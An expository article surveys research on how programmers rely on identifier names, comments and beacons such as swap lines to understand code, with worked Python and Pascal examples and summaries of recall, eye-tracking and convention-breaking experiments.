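# How names, comments and familiar patterns lead readers to misjudge what code does

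## How programmers work out what code does

Program comprehension is finding out what existing code does, usually code that somebody else wrote. Programmers do it before they fix a fault, add a feature or reuse a component. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, cites estimates that maintenance accounts for half of all effort in software development, and that understanding the program accounts for about half of maintenance. Experiments began in the early 1970s without any theory behind them, so nobody could explain why one tool might be better than another, as Storey notes in *Theories, Methods and Tools in Program Comprehension*. The theories that followed borrowed from research on reading prose and on problem solving. In two of the best known, by Ruven Brooks and Elliot Soloway, experienced programmers recognise what a program does from names, comments and familiar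 patterns, and seldom work it out line by line.

### What the computer uses and what the reader uses

A program's behaviour, or semantics, is what it does when it runs. Much of the text in a source file has no effect on it. An identifier is a name the programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function or class. The computer needs identifiers only to tell things apart, so a programmer can rename `total` to `x` or `banana` throughout without changing the output, unless other code looks the variable up by its name. A comment is text that a programmer writes for other readers. The Python interpreter skips ordinary comments but stores docstrings, which describe whole functions, so that help tools can display them. A function computes the same result with or without a docstring.

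A human reader has a harder job, because they want to know what the code is for. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem* gives the example of a program that "reserves an airline seat". The code is a condition that requests a seat on a flight and tests whether it is available, followed by a call that reserves the seat for a customer. Anyone changing the program needs both descriptions and needs to know which lines correspond to which idea. In this example, only the identifiers show that the code is about an airline. If `seat`, `flight` and `customer` were replaced with `a`, `b` and `c`, and the functions were renamed to match, the program would run exactly as before, but a reader could no longer tell a seat reservation from a library loan.

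Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues describe identifier names and comments as the two main sources of information about a program's subject matter. Many functions have no comments, so their readers depend almost entirely on the names. In *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, Soloway (1986) made a similar point to teachers of programming, saying that a program has two audiences, a computer that needs a mechanism and a human reader who needs an explanation. The computer runs the mechanism without checking that the explanation matches it.

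### Brooks's theory: guess first, then look for evidence

The classic account of how readers use names and comments is Brooks's *Towards a theory of the comprehension of computer programs* (1983). In this theory, programmers translate a real-world problem into code through several intermediate stages. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a survey of six comprehension models by von Mayrhauser and Vans, illustrates this with stock control. The programmer starts with goods on shelves, moves to accounting (what counts as the cost of holding them), then to arithmetic, and finally to the syntax of a programming language. A reader has to reconstruct these stages, and in Brooks's theory does so from the top down, starting with the real-world problem and working towards the code.

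Readers begin with a hypothesis, a provisional belief about what a piece of code is for. According to Tiemens, they form the first one as soon as they have any information about the program, and hearing its name is usually enough. This first hypothesis is vague, such as "this program produces invoices", and readers have it before they look at any code.

A reader's broad hypothesis about what a program does leads to narrower ones. If the program produces invoices, then presumably it reads orders somewhere, works out what each customer owes and prints the result. Readers draw these expectations from what they know about invoicing and about programming. They work through one hypothesis in detail before turning to the next, and they choose which to pursue according to their purpose. Someone fixing a badly formatted printout may never form a hypothesis about the calculation.

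The descent ends when a hypothesis concerns an operation that should be visible in the code. The reader then scans the code for beacons, which are visible features that readers take as signs of a particular structure or operation. The usual example is a pair of loops inside which the program compares two values and swaps them, which suggests sorting. Von Mayrhauser and Vans also count a procedure's name, `Sort`, as a beacon for sorting. The term predates the 1983 theory. In *Recognition in a Program Understanding System*, Fickas and Brooks (1979) proposed beacons as a guide for software that matches a high-level plan against code. Susan Wiedenbeck later used recall experiments to test whether human experts use them.

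A beacon suggests what code does but doesn't prove it. Code that swaps two values may be part of a sort, but it could also be part of an "undo" command. Readers scan for the beacons they expect from their current hypothesis, but they also notice unusually strong ones unrelated to it. A reader who notices what looks like a sort tends to include sorting in a later hypothesis.

When the evidence seems sufficient, the reader binds lines of code to the hypothesis, mentally marking them as explained. The reader then returns to an earlier unresolved hypothesis and repeats the procedure. In this theory, the reader fully understands the program only if the first hypothesis and the narrower ones are correct and every line belongs to exactly one of them.

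### Where checking stops

In the theory, readers stop checking a line once they have bound it to a hypothesis. The hypothesis only has to satisfy the reader, who need not run the code or follow a value through it. The line now has an explanation, so the reader has no reason to return to it unless something else goes wrong.

How much a reader should check before binding a hypothesis to code depends partly on the language. Tiemens takes the hypothesis that a variable named `PI` contains 3.1415. In Pascal, a one-line constant declaration is enough to confirm it. In COBOL, the programmer can set `PI` to 3.1415 at the start, but a later statement could overwrite it, so the reader would have to check that none does. A COBOL reader who stops at the first assignment will nearly always be right but won't have verified the hypothesis.

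Readers resume checking a hypothesis when they have trouble binding it to the code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list the ways a hypothesis can fail: the reader cannot find code that would confirm it, one piece of code fits several hypotheses, or some code remains unexplained. The reader can then adopt a different hypothesis or reassign lines among the existing ones. Tiemens expects readers to reassign lines most of the time, because people can rarely think of many other hypotheses that would account for the same behaviour. For example, if a program prints its numbers in ascending order, a reader will go on believing that it sorts them even after searching for sorting code and finding none. Readers therefore tend to explain leftover lines in a way that fits their original guess. If a wrong hypothesis appears to account for every line, the reader has no reason to check it again.

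Brooks's theory had little evidence behind it. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list self-observation as its experimental basis. They object that the theory only runs from the problem down to the code, whereas the programmers they had watched moved both ways. They also complain that it doesn't specify what form a reader's knowledge takes. Soloway's work is much more specific about this.

### Soloway's plans and discourse rules

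Soloway's group at Yale University described experts' knowledge in terms of goals and plans. A goal is an intention behind the code, and a plan is a stock fragment of code that experienced programmers know as the usual way to reach a goal. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) give the example of a running-total loop, which sets a total to zero, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it to the total. A reader who knows this plan can identify it from a single line, `Total = Total + New`, and then match the neighbouring lines to the rest of the plan.

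Real programs combine plans. In Soloway's worked example, a programmer computing an average needs one plan for summing the inputs and another for counting them. Since the program passes through the data only once, both plans have to share one loop. After the loop, a further plan prevents division by zero by testing whether there was any input. To understand the finished program, a reader has to work backwards from lines to plans, and from plans to goals.

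Plans also let readers infer code they have not yet seen. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* treats a plan as a form with slots. The plan for a counter has slots for the starting value, the update, and the context, which is a loop. Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time and asked what each new instruction told them and what they now expected elsewhere. They inferred a counter and a loop from the declaration of an integer variable named `I`, and the name itself was a cue. They inferred from `I:=1` that a line `I:=I+1` would follow.

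Such expectations are safe only if other programmers write in the usual way. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich called the conventions that govern how plans combine into programs "rules of programming discourse". These rules are unwritten, but readers expect programs to follow them. O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, lists several, including that a variable's name should reflect its function, that a program should not contain code that never runs, and that a programmer should use `while` only for something that may have to happen more than once. The naming rule lets a reader assume that a variable called `UserSelection` has to do with input, as Tiemens puts it, and that one called `SquareRoot` probably does not, though no compiler enforces the rule. Soloway and Ehrlich also tested how experts are affected when programs break such rules.

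According to Tiemens, readers in Brooks's theory work top-down, from an expectation to the code, while readers in Soloway's work mainly bottom-up, from recognised plans to the goals they serve. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, however, classify Soloway's model as top-down. O'Brien's description of the process shows how it can be seen either way. The programmer scans the code, comes across a beacon, expects a certain plan because of it, and looks for the plan's other parts. Moving from the beacon to the expected plan is bottom-up, and searching the code for the rest of that plan is top-down.

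In Brooks's account, a bad name can mislead readers before they have seen any code, while in Soloway's, a familiar-looking line can mislead them without any help from a name. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) complicates both accounts. The experienced programmers in that research first worked out the procedure, the order in which things happen, and only later the program's function. Those who understood the program best kept connecting steps in the code to things in the world, while those who understood it least focused on either the program text or the real-world problem.

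### A function that does less than its name suggests

A constructed example shows the mechanism at work. Here is a short Python function:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    """Return the items without duplicates, in their original order."""
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if not result or item != result[-1]:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

The function returns `[3, 5]` for the list `[3, 3, 5]`, which agrees with the docstring, but it contradicts the docstring by returning `[3, 5, 3]` for `[3, 3, 5, 3]`.

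The first line is enough for a reader to complete Brooks's first step. The name `remove_duplicates` suggests the hypothesis that the function removes duplicates, and most programmers could say what that involves without reading further. The docstring then suggests two narrower hypotheses, that no value appears twice in the result and that the remaining values keep their order. The second is true, because the function only ever adds items to the end of `result`, in the order it processes them. A reader who checks that half of the docstring will find it accurate and may well assume the other half is too.

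The body also looks right. An empty list, a loop over the input, a condition, an `append` and a final `return` make up the standard plan for filtering a list. When the filter is meant to remove duplicates, the reader expects the condition to compare the new item with the items already kept. The condition is such a comparison and contains both `item` and `result`, so in Détienne's terms the slot has a plausible filler. The reader takes the line to mean "skip anything already in the result", and no line remains unexplained.

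The trouble is in `result[-1]`, which is Python's notation for the last element of a list. The function compares each item with the one value it kept most recently and with nothing else. A trace of the longer input shows where that goes wrong:

| Item | Last item kept | Different? | `result` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | no comparison | `[3]` |
| 3 | 3 | no | `[3]` |
| 5 | 3 | yes | `[3, 5]` |
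| 3 | 5 | yes | `[3, 5, 3]` |

The last row shows that the hypothesis is wrong. The function compares the final 3 with 5 and keeps the 3 because they differ, even though the list already starts with a 3. For the docstring to be true, the condition would have to be `item not in result`, which checks every item kept so far.

The function actually collapses runs of equal neighbours. The same code would be correct if it were named `collapse_repeats` and had a matching docstring. On a sorted list, it gives the same result as removing all duplicates, because equal values are adjacent, so a test on `[1, 1, 2, 3, 3]` would reassure the reader. This is technically one of the failures that von Mayrhauser and Vans describe, in which a piece of code fits two hypotheses. But a reader can notice the conflict only after thinking of the second hypothesis, and the name, the docstring and the loop all suggest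 the first.

### Why readers rely on cues anyway

Readers have good reason to rely on names, comments and familiar patterns. Von Mayrhauser and Vans distinguish deep reasoning, which analyses in detail how the parts of a program affect one another, from shallow reasoning, which matches code to known plans without that analysis. They note that many experts reason shallowly when they recognise a familiar plan. Tracing `remove_duplicates` by hand takes a minute or so, but a large program has thousands of functions, most of which call others. A reader who trusted no names would have to trace all the functions underneath before trusting the one on top. Most names and comments are also roughly right, since programmers usually write them to help. Letovsky and Soloway watched professionals guess the purpose of code from nearby lines, documentation and identifiers, and they say that this strategy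 often works but can introduce false assumptions.

Storey describes a study in which Littman and colleagues observed programmers extending a database program. Some traced the flow of control and data through the whole program, and others read only the parts that seemed relevant to their task. Those who read selectively missed some interactions between parts of the program and made more errors.

Good cues, such as descriptive names, help programmers understand code faster. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a web-based experiment in which 88 Java developers looked for a defect in short pieces of code. They found semantic defects, which are errors in what the code does, about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive, and they changed their reading direction less often. The advantage disappeared when the defect was a syntax error,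 which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for.

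## Swap lines in sorting programs: recall and eye-tracking experiments

Susan Wiedenbeck's *Beacons in computer program comprehension* (1986) put Brooks's idea of beacons to an experimental test. Expert and novice programmers briefly studied a short sorting program and then wrote down what they could remember of it. Wiedenbeck treated the lines that swap two values as beacons and compared how well each group recalled them with how well it recalled everything else. Tiemens gives the results:

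| | Beacon lines recalled | Other lines recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Experts recalled 64 percentage points more of the swap lines than novices did, but only 17 points more of the rest of the program. According to Tiemens, only two differences were statistically significant: experts recalled the swap lines better than novices did, and better than they recalled other lines. Novices recalled the swap lines less well than other lines, but this difference could be chance.

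### Why memory was the measure

Wiedenbeck assumed that if people remember part of a program well after a brief look, that part mattered to their understanding of it. The experiment relied on this assumption because Wiedenbeck could not directly observe which lines programmers used to work out what the program did.

Other research gave this assumption some support. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of program comprehension research describes several recall experiments. Shneiderman (1976) asked people to memorise two programs, one that worked and one with its lines in random order, and concluded that experienced programmers group statements together and remember their meaning more than their wording. Schmidt (1986) had programmers study a program line by line, recall it and answer questions about it. The results supported using recall to measure comprehension.

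But if experts remember meaning, the 77% becomes harder to interpret. Swapping two values usually takes three assignments, nearly always the same ones, which save one value, overwrite it with the other, and put the saved value in the other's place. An expert who remembered only that the program sorted by swapping could write those lines from general knowledge. Tiemens mentions that experts sometimes remembered seeing a sort but not that it was a Shellsort, a method that begins by comparing values far apart in the list. We would expect this if they were partly reconstructing the program. They must have recognised the sort somehow, but not necessarily from the swap.

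A recognition test reduces this problem because participants don't have to write code. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, measured how quickly and accurately novice, intermediate and expert programmers responded in such a test. In a 1994 experiment by Davies, summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, programmers memorised programs and then judged whether individual lines had come from them. Some of the lines were "focal", meaning more important to the program. Davies concluded that experts connect focal lines to their knowledge of how programs are built, and that novices lack complete knowledge of this kind. This supports Wiedenbeck's view that some lines matter more than others to experts, although an expert could also accept a line as familiar because they would expect to see it.

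### Why novices remembered the other lines better

Tiemens offers two explanations for the novices' result, both based on the program's layout. Novices tended to recall the program in order from the top, and many of the beacon lines were deep inside it. Keywords such as `begin` and `end`, which mark the boundaries of a block of code, were also on their own lines, and Wiedenbeck counted these lines as non-beacons.

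A constructed example shows how much this can matter. The following Pascal procedure is not Wiedenbeck's program, but it also sorts a list by swapping:

```pascal
procedure Arrange(var a: List; n: integer);
var
  i, j, t: integer;
begin
  for i := 1 to n - 1 do
  begin
    for j := 1 to n - i do
    begin
      if a[j] > a[j + 1] then
      begin
        t := a[j];
        a[j] := a[j + 1];
        a[j + 1] := t
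      end
    end
  end
end;
```

The procedure has 17 lines. The swap takes up three of them, starting on line 11, and eight of the other 14 contain only `begin` or `end`. A novice who remembered only the first four lines would score 0% on the beacon lines and 29% on the others. A novice who remembered only the `begin` and `end` lines would score 57% on the others without understanding anything about the procedure.

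The novices' figures fit a reader who starts at the top and runs out of time or memory, so they don't show that novices found the other lines more informative. Eye-tracking research also suggests that novices read this way. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reports a consistent finding that novices tend to follow code sequentially, while experts move between regions according to control flow and their changing hypotheses.

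The layout does not explain the experts' result as easily, because they saw the same program, with the same keywords and deeply nested swap, and still did best on the swap lines.

### A beacon in the wrong program

Remembering a swap line does not show that readers used it to decide what the program does. The experts in the 1986 experiment were also right that the program sorted. To find out whether readers rely on a beacon, an experimenter has to change it and see whether their beliefs about the program change too.

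Wiedenbeck studied beacons again with Jean Scholtz in 1989, and then in *The initial stage of program comprehension* (1991). The *Extended Online Appendix* describes four studies in the 1991 paper, all with novice and advanced programmers. One compared programs containing beacons with programs in which Wiedenbeck had disguised them. Another compared typical and untypical versions of programs. A third used some programs with a false beacon, a feature that suggested an operation the program did not perform. In each of these studies, participants described what the program did, rated their confidence that they had understood it, and recalled the code.

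False beacons tended to mislead readers about what the program did. The appendix reports this result without figures, so it is evidence that the effect exists, but not of how many readers were misled or how confident they were. The confidence ratings matter because they would distinguish readers who were guessing that the program was a sort from those who were sure of it and had stopped looking.

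Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did and made better use of them. Wiedenbeck also concluded that beacons can reduce how deeply readers have to study a program and how much of it they have to simulate, or work through step by step in their head. According to Détienne, experts debugging programs resorted to mental simulation when no name, familiar structure or documentation indicated the code's goal. Readers who skip the simulation because they trust a beacon also skip the check that would have revealed a false one.

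Wiedenbeck had to plant the false beacons, and few working programmers would put a pointless swap in their code. But swaps also have honest uses outside sorting. This fragment reverses a list:

```pascal
for i := 1 to n div 2 do
begin
  t := a[i];
  a[i] := a[n + 1 - i];
  a[n + 1 - i] := t
end
```

The code swaps two values inside a loop, as the sorting procedure does, but never compares them. A reader who assumes from the swap alone that the code sorts will be wrong, but could discover the mistake in a few seconds by looking for the comparison.

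The remaining study in the 1991 paper tested whether readers notice missing lines. Participants saw either a correct program or one of three versions with lines removed. They described what the program did and, if they thought it was incorrect, explained why. Removing a line is a good test of shallow reading because someone who recognises a familiar algorithm may supply the missing step from memory. The appendix gives only Wiedenbeck's general conclusions about beacons, not a separate result for the incomplete programs.

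### Binary search: ratings, timed judgements and eye movements

All these studies required someone to choose in advance which lines were beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) point out in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* that earlier researchers had relied on expert intuition. This is a weakness in the 1986 comparison because the 47% for other lines is an average, which could include a line that experts remembered even better than the swap.

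Crosby and colleagues instead tried to identify the beacons from what programmers did. They used a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating this on the rest. They ran three experiments on programmers with different levels of experience.

In one experiment, 45 programmers rated each line of the program by how much they learned about the program from it. The function header received the highest rating. A header gives a function's name and parameters. It is a different sort of beacon from a swap, which does part of the sorting, because the name in the header does none of the searching. A reader can also learn a great deal from a header without recognising anything about the algorithm. Later experiments tested names as beacons more directly by removing them from production code.

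Ratings can mislead because people may not know what they rely on. A programmer asked which line is most informative may pick the one that names the function because that sounds sensible. In another experiment, 30 programmers classified lines under time pressure, which left them less opportunity to reason about what the answer ought to be.

The remaining experiment recorded the eye movements of 19 people as they read the program. Comments drew the most fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place). But comments also took up the largest area of the program, and a larger area attracts more fixations even if the reader has no preference for it. After adjusting for length, Crosby and colleagues found that experienced readers looked most at complex statements. Novices barely distinguished between the different parts of the program, and the researchers concluded that novices did not appear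 to use beacons.

*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) summarises the results as showing at least two types of beacon: a single line with a mnemonic cue to what the code does, and a more complex type that indicates the program's main goals. This seems right and helps explain why the methods disagree. Readers can take in a header quickly and may learn from it at once what the code does, so they can rate it highly without spending long on it. A complex statement takes longer to work out, whether or not it is more informative.

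The types may also play different parts in a reader's reasoning. *Source Code Comprehension* describes an experiment with eight industrial developers by researchers who distinguished beacons that trigger a hypothesis from beacons that confirm one the reader already has. Expert programmers used both and sometimes also worked up from individual lines. A header usually comes first, so it is well placed to trigger a hypothesis that the reader then tries to confirm in the body.

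### Looking at a line and trusting it

Researchers usually justify using eye movements by the "eye–mind assumption" of Just and Carpenter (1980), which *Beacons and Novice Programming Comprehension* (Noone and Mooney, 2019) describes as the idea that longer fixations mean more mental processing. A reader may process a line more because it seems useful, difficult or suspicious, so longer fixations don't by themselves show that programmers trust the line.

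Current research interprets the same eye-tracking measurements in several ways. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026) treats more fixations as a sign of both more attention and longer processing. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of people reviewing code labelled as written by a language model, uses total fixation time to measure how long a developer spends reviewing code. On that interpretation, looking longer means checking more, which is nearly the opposite of trusting. A reader who doubts a comment may keep returning to compare it with the code, whereas one who believes it may glance at it only once.

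*From Tokens to Structure* notes that researchers often combine eye tracking with interviews, surveys or measures of performance because eye movements can reflect different mental states. The results don't always match. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) describes a comparison in which experts made more fixations than novices, but the researchers found no evidence that the groups differed in how reliable they considered the code or how willing they were to reuse it. The comparison was between groups of people, not lines of code, so it doesn't rule out a connection between looking and trust, but it doesn't support one either.

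Noone and Mooney's own experiment shows how easily the inference can go wrong. They tracked the eyes of 24 experienced undergraduate programmers who read ten short Java examples and chose the output of each from a list. They marked an area of code as a possible beacon if most of those who answered correctly had either spent a large share of their time on it or gone straight to it and answered quickly. These areas included conditions, the limits of nested loops, and lines such as `result += array[i]`, which adds each item in an array to a total.

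However, the task was to predict the output. Finding the total meant working through `result += array[i]` once for every item, so people would look at that line for a long time even if they recognised its purpose immediately. The people Noone and Mooney studied were successful, but their success may have come from careful calculation on those lines. A quick glance followed by a correct answer is better evidence of a beacon, but the criterion groups it with slow, careful calculation.

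It can be hard to tell from eye-tracking data which line a reader is looking at. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, the eye tracker's error was about 0.6 of a line on the screen, so a fixation near the edge of one line might belong to the line above or below. This matters little when researchers compare large areas, such as comments and code, but more when they want to know whether a reader looked at a swap or at the comparison above it.

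Noone and Mooney planned a follow-up that would test cause and effect by making beacons, including incorrect ones, flash while students read. They took the design from Grant and Spivey's (2003) experiment on a medical puzzle, in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with lasers without harming the tissue around it. About a third solved it from a plain diagram. When the skin in the diagram pulsed slightly, 67% did, because the solution depends on where the beams pass through the skin. When a different part pulsed, about a third still solved it, so drawing attention to the wrong place did not make people do worse. A false beacon in a program can do more harm because it also has a meaning, and a swap suggests sorting to anyone who has learned how sorting programs work.

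Even a reader who accepts that suggestion may then check it. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) lists three ways in which developers test a hypothesis that came from a beacon: reading line by line and simulating the program, running it on chosen test cases, or looking for other beacons that contradict the hypothesis. They switch between these methods depending on the program and the hypothesis. In *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), Heinonen, Lehtelä, Hellas and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found that programmers use cues such as familiar code patterns, comments and names both to form expectations about code and to verify hypotheses. A reader who relies on such cues for checking may confirm one misleading cue with another. Of the beacon experiments, the 1991 false-beacon study is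 the most relevant to whether readers catch such mistakes, because it compared what they believed the program did with what it actually did.

### From textbook algorithms to ordinary code

Sorting and binary search suit these experiments because almost every trained programmer has seen them. The programs are short and have well-known names, and an expert can recognise them from a few lines. These same features make them unlike much everyday code, which checks a form, converts a date or passes data from one service to another, and may have no line as distinctive as a swap.

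There is some evidence that people also use beacons when reading programs that aren't textbook examples. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled form, often without the original source code. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) describes research by Votipka and colleagues that identified the beacons reverse engineers use. The reverse engineers relied throughout on text strings and on calls to APIs, the ready-made functions that a system or library provides. They used user interface elements at the start, and later turned to constants, variable names and the structure of loops and conditions, among other features.

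Few of these cues resemble a swap line, and some are safer to trust than others. A standard encryption routine will encrypt whatever data the program passes to it, though that may not be the data the reader has in mind. But if the program defines its own function called `encrypt`, that function may not encrypt anything. An experiment on sorting programs can't show how readers weigh these different kinds of evidence.

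Selective reading also occurs in larger programs. *GazePrinter* (2026) evaluated a tool that shows novices where experts looked in an unfamiliar codebase. Experts viewed the fewest lines on average and never more than 58 in a single file, while the maximum in the other groups, mostly novices, was around 90. This is consistent with experts knowing which parts to skip, but they may have relied on the file structure or their knowledge of what the task required rather than on beacons.

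The wider literature has the same limitations as the beacon experiments. Heinonen and colleagues found that most studies of programmers' mental models took place in laboratories, most often with tasks that involved no coding. Many used languages such as BASIC and Fortran, and almost none involved APIs. Students were the most common participants. Researchers measured general computing experience in 63 studies but experience with the task in only ten. This is a serious gap for research on beacons, because a programmer with twenty years in payroll systems may recognise a tax calculation instantly but have to think about a Shellsort.

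Experts may not share as many patterns as the sorting experiments suggest. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Vessey (1987) asked expert and novice programmers to study a program and then write one that produced the same output. Experts did better, but the patterns programmers used varied greatly and did not follow standard scripts. A line that is a beacon for one experienced programmer may therefore mean little to another, particularly when it doesn't come from an algorithm they both learned as students.

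In a task closer to ordinary work, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) asked experienced programmers to modify a program while thinking aloud. As Brooks's theory predicts, the programmers used beacons to form hypotheses about what the code did, and they mostly worked from those hypotheses down to the code. They read from the bottom up when a hypothesis failed, when they had none, or when the code was directly relevant to the change. A misleading beacon is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in the surrounding code, which the programmer needs to know about but does not plan to change.

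## Expert programmers given programs that break naming and coding conventions

In their 1984 experiments, Soloway and Ehrlich tested whether experts use discourse rules, the unwritten conventions of programming, to understand code. They wrote pairs of short Pascal programs. One version in each pair combined its plans, or stock fragments of code, in the usual way, and the other broke a discourse rule, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Davies, who reviews these experiments, notes that every version ran and that the two versions in most pairs computed the same values. Earlier researchers had often compared a normal program with one whose lines were in random order.

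In the main experiment, novice and expert programmers saw a program with a line missing and wrote the line they thought best completed it. Nobody told them what the program was for. Experts were right 61% of the time overall and novices 48%, but experts did no better than novices on the versions that broke a coding convention.

Later researchers sometimes describe this result a little too strongly. According to *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Soloway and Ehrlich showed that unconventional programs are hard to understand, particularly for more experienced programmers. Experts did lose more accuracy than novices when a program broke a rule, but they fell only to the novices' level, so the experiment shows that expertise can stop helping but not that it makes readers worse.

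### A variable called LeastLetter that holds the greatest letter

One of the pairs that Davies reproduces turns on a misleading name. Translated from Pascal into Python, with the original variable names, the unconventional version is:

```python
LeastLetter = 'a'
for I in range(10):
    Letter = input()
    if Letter > LeastLetter:
        LeastLetter = Letter
print(LeastLetter)
```

The program reads ten lower-case letters and prints the one that comes latest in the alphabet, although it stores that letter in a variable called `LeastLetter`. The conventional version starts the variable at `'z'` and uses `<` in place of `>`, so it prints the earliest letter, as the name suggests. (Davies's caption labels the two versions the wrong way round.)

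Suppose the comparison sign is missing and a reader has to supply it. The name suggests `<`, because a program looking for the least letter should keep a new letter only if it is smaller than the one it has. Here is what each sign would do if the first three letters were m, d and t:

| Letter read | `LeastLetter` with `>` | `LeastLetter` with `<` |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | a |
| m | m | a |
| d | m | a |
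| t | t | a |

The starting value is `a`, and no letter comes before `a`, so with `<` the program prints `a` whatever the user types. The sign should therefore be `>`.

Experts know a standard plan for finding the smallest of several values: start with something large, compare each new value with the one kept so far, and keep the smaller. The name `LeastLetter` brings that plan to mind, and the loop and the assignment fit it. An expert following the plan can fill in the missing sign as `<` without working anything out. The only line that doesn't fit is `LeastLetter = 'a'`, which looks like an ordinary starting value. The word "least" may mislead novices too, but they are less likely to have a complete routine ready to go with it.

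The program would still run with `<`, so `<` isn't strictly an error, but the loop would have no effect on the output. A reader who rejects `<` relies on another discourse rule, that programmers don't normally write useless loops. To answer correctly, the reader has to notice that the two conventions conflict and give up the one about names.

### Three correct answers out of 44

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, published separate results for one pair. Both versions compute the average of the numbers a user types in, and the user types 99999 to show that there are no more. The central part of the unconventional version, slightly simplified, is:

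```pascal
Sum := -99999;
{ missing line }
repeat
  readln(Num);
  Sum := Sum + Num;
  Count := Count + 1
until Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
writeln(Average)
```

The loop adds 99999 to the total and counts it as one of the numbers before it stops. Starting `Sum` at -99999 cancels the unwanted addition. The missing line has to cancel the extra count in the same way, so the answer is `Count := -1`. If the user types 10, 20 and 99999, `Sum` ends at 30 and `Count` at 2, and the program correctly prints 15. With the usual `Count := 0`, the count would end at 3 and the program would print 10.

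In the conventional version, an `if` statement keeps 99999 out of both calculations, and `Count := 0` is correct. Of the 47 programmers who saw that version, 37 gave the right answer. Only three of the 44 who saw the other version did. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but its table and test statistic agree on these counts.)

The three who wrote `Count := -1` took almost four minutes on average. The 41 who got it wrong took about 2.4 minutes, little more than the 2.3 minutes for correct answers to the conventional version. Most of them probably didn't notice anything that called for extra thought, although some may have noticed and given up. Three people are too few for a reliable average, but the difference in time between right and wrong answers was significantly larger for the unconventional program than for the conventional one.

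These "advanced" programmers were students who had completed at least two semesters of programming, not seasoned professionals. The experiment also had no novice group, so it can't show that experience made the wrong answer more likely. Détienne supplies part of the missing evidence by describing Soloway's research, in which experts completing unconventional programs tended to give the answer that would have suited the conventional version, as they would if they were relying on their knowledge of plans.

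### When experts resolve the conflict

Experts don't always follow the most obvious convention. Soloway and Ehrlich (1982), in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, used a program that prints ten square roots, with one line missing from its loop. The missing line had to give the variable `N` a new value. The next line made `N` positive if it was negative, which would be pointless unless the values came from outside the program, so the right answer was to read `N` from the user.

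One version added `N := 0` before the loop. Programmers who initialize a variable by assignment usually update it by assignment too, so this line suggested an answer such as `N := N + 1`. With the added line, 15 of 45 novices wrote an assignment, compared with 7 of 51 without it. The more experienced programmers mostly had the program read the value in both versions.

The added line did affect the experienced programmers' speed. They answered faster than novices when the cues agreed, but significantly more slowly when the cues conflicted. Soloway and Ehrlich concluded that only the experienced group was sensitive to the conflict.

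Experience helped readers here but not in the averaging program, most likely because the line protecting the square root belonged to a familiar plan, and that plan led to the right answer. Experts had two known patterns to choose between. The averaging program started a counter at -1, which belongs to no common plan, so readers had to work out what the loop did to get the right answer.

### Memory for the unusual lines

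Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 recall study tested only experts, who had to remember lines of code they had seen. The researchers showed them each program three times, and half of the programs were unconventional. After the first viewing, the experts wrote down as much of the program as they could, word for word. After each later viewing, they could add to their answer or correct it.

The two versions of a program differed in only two "critical" lines. Experts recalled more of these lines from the conventional programs and tended to recall them earlier. Soloway and Ehrlich had predicted this, reasoning that people recall the most typical members of a category first. In a conventional program, the critical lines are typical examples of a plan, but in an unconventional one they belong to no plan the reader knows.

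Experts may have reconstructed the conventional lines from general knowledge, as with the swap lines in sorting programs. If so, the result would be weak evidence about memory but still useful evidence about misreading, because readers who fill gaps with what programs usually contain will get unusual lines wrong. To confirm this, we would need to know how often experts replaced an unusual line with its conventional counterpart, but Davies reports only how many critical lines they recalled.

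### Ten small Python programs

In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked programmers to predict the exact output of complete programs. They marked each answer out of ten, giving full marks only for an exact match and partial credit for some errors. Of the 162 participants, 130 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants had programmed for an average of 6.9 years but had used Python for an average of only two, and 94 had used it for a year or less.

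Each participant saw ten programs, with one version of each chosen at random from two or three. In all, 1,007 of the 1,602 answers were perfect, and people with more Python experience did better overall. The effect of experience varied between programs:

| Program | What a reader might expect | Effect of more experience |
|---|---|---|
| `between` | A later step uses the results of earlier ones | One particular error became more common |
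| `overload` | Nearby `+` signs all do the same job | Mixed uses caused a longer delay |
| `initvar` | A running total starts at 0 | The predicted increase in errors did not appear |
| `order` | Functions appear in the order in which the program uses them | A different order caused less delay |
| `scope` | A function called `twice` doubles the variable it receives | Errors became less common |

The clearest harm was in `between`, a program that picks out the numbers in list `x` between 2 and 10 and prints 8, 7 and 9. It does the same for list `y` with different limits and prints 1, 0, 8 and 1. Finally, it prints 8, 9 and 0, the numbers that the two original lists share. But 22% of participants answered with only 8, the one number that the two filtered lists share. One of them explained afterwards that using the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step.

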